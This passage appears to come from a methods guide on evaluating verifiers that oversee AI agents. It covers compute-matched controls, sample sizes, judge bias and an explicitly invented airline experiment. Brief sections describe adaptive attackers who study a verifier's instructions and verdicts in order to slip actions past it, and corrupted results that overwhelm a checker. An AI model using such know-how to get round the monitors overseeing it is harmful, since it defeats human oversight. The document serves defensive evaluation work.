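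Feedback did better in *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), where each search for numerical formulas had 12 calls. The verifier accepted 55.0% of proposals when the model was given full results for earlier ones, 16.7% when it was given no earlier proposals, and 13.3% with random search. Each kind of task therefore needs its own test of whether feedback is a better use of calls than fresh attempts.

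The near-perfect verifier needs access to the right answer but must not pass it to the agent, because the arm would then measure the value of a hint. The experimenter should decide beforehand how the agent in the matched-compute arm will use its extra tokens, for example by reasoning for longer or by taking a vote over several attempts. If the system is a team, it is useful to add an arm with a single agent that has the same verifier and budget, as *PACE* recommends.

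### A matched-token test on synthetic websites

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a matched-token control in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, a study of artificial websites for training web agents. A language model writes each site, including its database and tasks, but many of the sites don't work. In one shop, a mouse cost $24.99 in the product list and $34.99 on its own page, and no checkout button recorded an order, so no agent could have completed the purchase.

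The researchers count a task as feasible if a search finds at least one sequence of actions that completes it. They compared several ways of finding and repairing defects in 500 sites. Their method uses four specialized verifiers, which send each other requests to recheck the parts that a defect might affect. It then repairs defects in order of importance and dependency. Because the full method used almost three times as many tokens as a single verifier, they also tested a version with only one round of coordination.

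| Method | Tokens per site | Feasible tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| No verification | – | 48.6% |
| One general verifier | 41,800 | 70.4% |
| Five runs of one verifier, with a vote | 207,400 | 79.6% |
| Specialized verifiers, matched tokens | 42,500 | 87.4% |
| Specialized verifiers, full method | 116,400 | 94.8% |

The full method beat the single verifier by 24.4 points, and it still led by 17.0 points when the two had nearly the same token budget. Most of the lead therefore came from how the method used its tokens. But both matched arms include checking, so the comparison doesn't show whether checking beats no checking at equal compute. Testing that would require an arm that spends about 42,000 tokens on writing the site more carefully instead of checking it.

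Feasibility also differs from an agent's success. Simple rule-based checks raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 53.2%, yet people's success on them fell from 36.9% to 27.2%. The repair process used the same feasibility test that produced the main scores, so the researchers added an independent audit. The full method's feasibility rate was 92.9% when checked by a separate program and 91.7% by manual replay, both close to the original 94.8%.

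The token counts are less certain. The paper gives a total of about 18 million tokens for building all the sites, but 500 sites at 116,400 tokens each would need 58 million. The counts may come from a subset of sites, in which case the comparison could still be fair, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### What to record

For each run, the experimenter should record:

- whether it ended in safe success, unsafe success, failure after breaking a rule, or failure without breaking one;
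- which steps were wrong and which the verifier rejected, to calculate *e*, *d* and *f*;
- what happened after each rejection, to calculate *r* separately for correct and wrong steps;
- calls, input tokens and output tokens, for the agent and the verifier separately;
- elapsed time, including the median and the 95th percentile across runs;
- the minutes people spent approving actions, taking over tasks and repairing damage.

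Human work belongs in this list because a verifier that sends every difficult case to a person can otherwise appear inexpensive.

The rates *d* and *f* need to be measured separately for each condition. The verifier in *Don't Blindly Trust It* accepted no corrupted results in its tests with Qwen, but its acceptance counts imply that it rejected about 28% of clean results when 30% of results were corrupted, and about 72% when 70% were. It compared each result with a second one and rejected a clean result whenever the second was corrupted. A value of *f* measured when few results were corrupted would therefore have been far too low during an attack.

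### Drawing a frontier with uncertainty

A single weighted score, such as the success rate minus twice the violation rate, includes an implicit judgement about how bad a violation is. Readers can make that judgement themselves from a Pareto frontier, but a design can end up on the frontier by luck.

Resampling shows how much the frontier depends on which tasks happened to be in the experiment. The analyst draws tasks at random from the experiment, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and includes every arm's results for each task drawn. The analyst then recalculates the averages and redraws the frontier, and repeats the whole process several thousand times. The evidence that a design belongs on the frontier is much stronger if it appears there in 95% of the redrawn versions than if it appears in 30%.

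Zhang, Xu and Chen resampled whole tasks in this way, but to estimate a single difference instead of a frontier. Agents with a written plan for the task had a success rate 7.2 points higher than agents given shuffled words of the same total length. The 90% interval ran from 1.2 to 13.4 points, so the plans probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

### How many runs are enough

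Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, with independent runs, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 runs per arm. With 150 runs per arm and success near 25%, as in the airline tests by Sah and colleagues, the smallest difference an experiment can reliably detect is about 14 points.

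Measuring rare violations takes still larger samples. Detecting a fall in the violation rate from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 runs per arm. If a check allows no violations in 150 independent runs, the true rate could still be about 2%.

Running the same tasks in both arms reduces the number of tasks needed, because a task that is hard for every design no longer adds noise to the comparison. Suppose success falls from 60% to 55% because 15% of all tasks succeed only without the check and 10% succeed only with it. The arms then differ on 25% of tasks, and about 780 tasks, each run once in each arm, are enough to detect the drop.

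Repeated runs of one task aren't independent, because an easy task tends to succeed and a hard one tends to fail. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, 150 runs (three for each of 50 tasks) give only as much information about average success as 75 independent runs. If the comparison isn't paired by task, this correlation raises the smallest detectable difference in success rate from 14 to 20 percentage points.

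Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both pairing and repetition. For two arms with the same amount of noise, it becomes

n = 7.85 × (ω² + 2σ²/K) / δ²

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *K* is the number of runs per task in each arm and δ is the difference to detect. The effect of checking has variance ω² across tasks, and results have variance σ² across runs of the same task. In the paired example, suppose ω² is 0.0275 and σ² is 0.11.

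| Runs per task in each arm | Tasks needed | Total runs per arm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 3 | 320 | 950 |
| 10 | 160 | 1,550 |

Repeating each task more times reduces the number of tasks needed but increases the total number of runs. Even unlimited repetition would require about 86 tasks, because repeating the same tasks can't show how the check affects tasks outside the sample.

Treating repeated or related results as independent makes an experiment look more precise than it is. Miller found that the correct standard error on one reading test was three times the naive one. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller also advises against reducing this variation by making a model's outputs less random, because that changes the behaviour under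 test.

To support the claim that checking leaves success unchanged, the experimenter sets a margin in advance, such as three percentage points either way, and tests whether the true difference lies inside it. A result of "no significant difference" in an ordinary test doesn't support that claim. If the two arms have different outcomes on 25% of tasks and the true effect is zero, the margin test needs about 2,400 paired tasks for 80% power.

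Testing many arms also produces false positives. Seven arms form 21 pairs, so about one pair would differ significantly at the 5% level even if every arm were equally good. The experimenter should name a few main comparisons beforehand and correct for their number. İşcan named three and calculated power of 72% and 83% for the two most important. If the effects were half as large as expected, power would fall to between 16% and 38%.

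### Errors in judges and attackers who adapt

Many experiments use a language model to judge whether a run broke a rule. Suppose the judge flags 90% of runs with violations and 5% of clean ones. If a check reduces the true violation rate from 20% to 9%, the measured rate falls from 22% to 12.7%. The experimenter can recover the true rate by subtracting 0.05 from the measured rate and dividing by 0.85.

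That correction fails if the judge makes different errors in different arms. Suppose checking has no effect, and 20% of runs break a rule in both arms. In the checked arm, the judge also reads the verifier's approvals and catches only half of the violations. The measured violation rates are then 14% in the checked arm and 22% in the unchecked arm, so checking appears to reduce violations by eight percentage points.

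Before judging, the experimenter should remove the verifier's comments and hide which arm each run came from. People should also label a random sample of runs from every arm, blind to the arm. Mao and colleagues had experts label 96 runs blind, which is enough to find large errors but too few to measure small ones in each arm. Even with 100 clean runs per arm, the 95% interval for a 5% false-flag rate is about plus or minus four percentage points. Using a different model from the verifier as the judge also helps, because a judge prone to the same errors will approve violations that the verifier missed.

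When attackers adapt, *d* falls as they learn what the verifier accepts. An adaptive test gives the attacker the verifier's instructions, its past verdicts and a fixed number of tries, which must be the same in every arm, including the unchecked one. If each try has a 5% chance of getting past the verifier, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent tries succeeds. The response to failure matters as much as the threshold, because a harness that ends the session after three rejections prevents most of those tries.

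### An invented experiment and its results

Suppose the airline runs 800 ordinary booking tasks once in each arm. The random-rejection arm matches the lenient threshold's rejection rate, and the matched-compute arm matches its average token use.

| Arm | Safe success | Unsafe success | Failed, rule broken | Failed, no rule broken | Mean tokens | P95 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No check | 56% | 9% | 11% | 24% | 40,000 | 95,000 |
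| Log only | 55% | 10% | 11% | 24% | 58,000 | 140,000 |
| Random rejection | 50% | 9% | 10% | 31% | 62,000 | 170,000 |
| Verifier, lenient | 61% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 62,000 | 165,000 |
| Verifier, strict | 56% | 1% | 2% | 41% | 70,000 | 230,000 |
| Near-perfect verifier | 66% | 0% | 1% | 33% | 61,000 | 160,000 |
| No check, same compute | 60% | 9% | 10% | 21% | 62,000 | 150,000 |

If any two arms differ in safe success on about a quarter of tasks, the 95% interval for the difference in their safe success rates is roughly ±3.4 percentage points.

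Running the verifier without acting on its verdicts adds 18,000 tokens and has no clear effect on success. Random rejections lower safe success by 5 points, so interruptions are harmful here. The lenient verifier scores 11 points higher than random rejection, so the benefit of its verdicts outweighs the harm from its interruptions.

The lenient verifier raises safe success by 5 points over no check, mostly by replacing unsafe successes with safe ones, so total success stays at 65%. An unchecked agent given the same number of tokens reaches 60% safe success, which is one point lower, and that difference could easily be chance. But that agent breaks a rule in 19% of runs, compared with 9% for the lenient verifier. The airline should therefore pay for the check to prevent violations rather than to raise safe success, since extra tokens for the agent raise it about as much.

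Safe success was 66% with the near-perfect verifier, which suggests that better verdicts could add about 5 points to the lenient verifier's rate. Even with almost perfect verdicts, the agent fails a third of tasks without breaking a rule, so the airline also needs an agent that is better at completing bookings.

No check, the lenient verifier and the strict verifier are the three practical designs on the frontier for safe success, violations and mean tokens. The unchecked agent with extra tokens just misses it. If that agent used exactly as many tokens as the lenient verifier, it would join the frontier in about 29% of resampled results, because its safe success is higher than the lenient verifier's in those results.

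Compared with the lenient threshold, the strict one lowers safe success by 5 points and prevents violations in another 6% of runs. Ignoring compute, the strict threshold is better if the harm from a violation is more than about 0.83 times the value of a safe success. Allowing for the uncertainty in safe success alone, this break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4. The strict threshold also leaves staff with 8 more failed tasks in every 100, which adds 40 minutes of work at five minutes per task.

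The airline also runs 200 attacks in each arm. Fixed attacks succeed 38% of the time without a check and 19% with the lenient verifier, a clear improvement. When attackers can adapt by studying the system and trying again, the rates are 41% and 34%. The 95% interval for that 7-point difference runs from about −2 to 17 points, so the check may not help against adaptive attackers. The airline would need about 750 adaptive attacks per arm to detect a difference of that size reliably.
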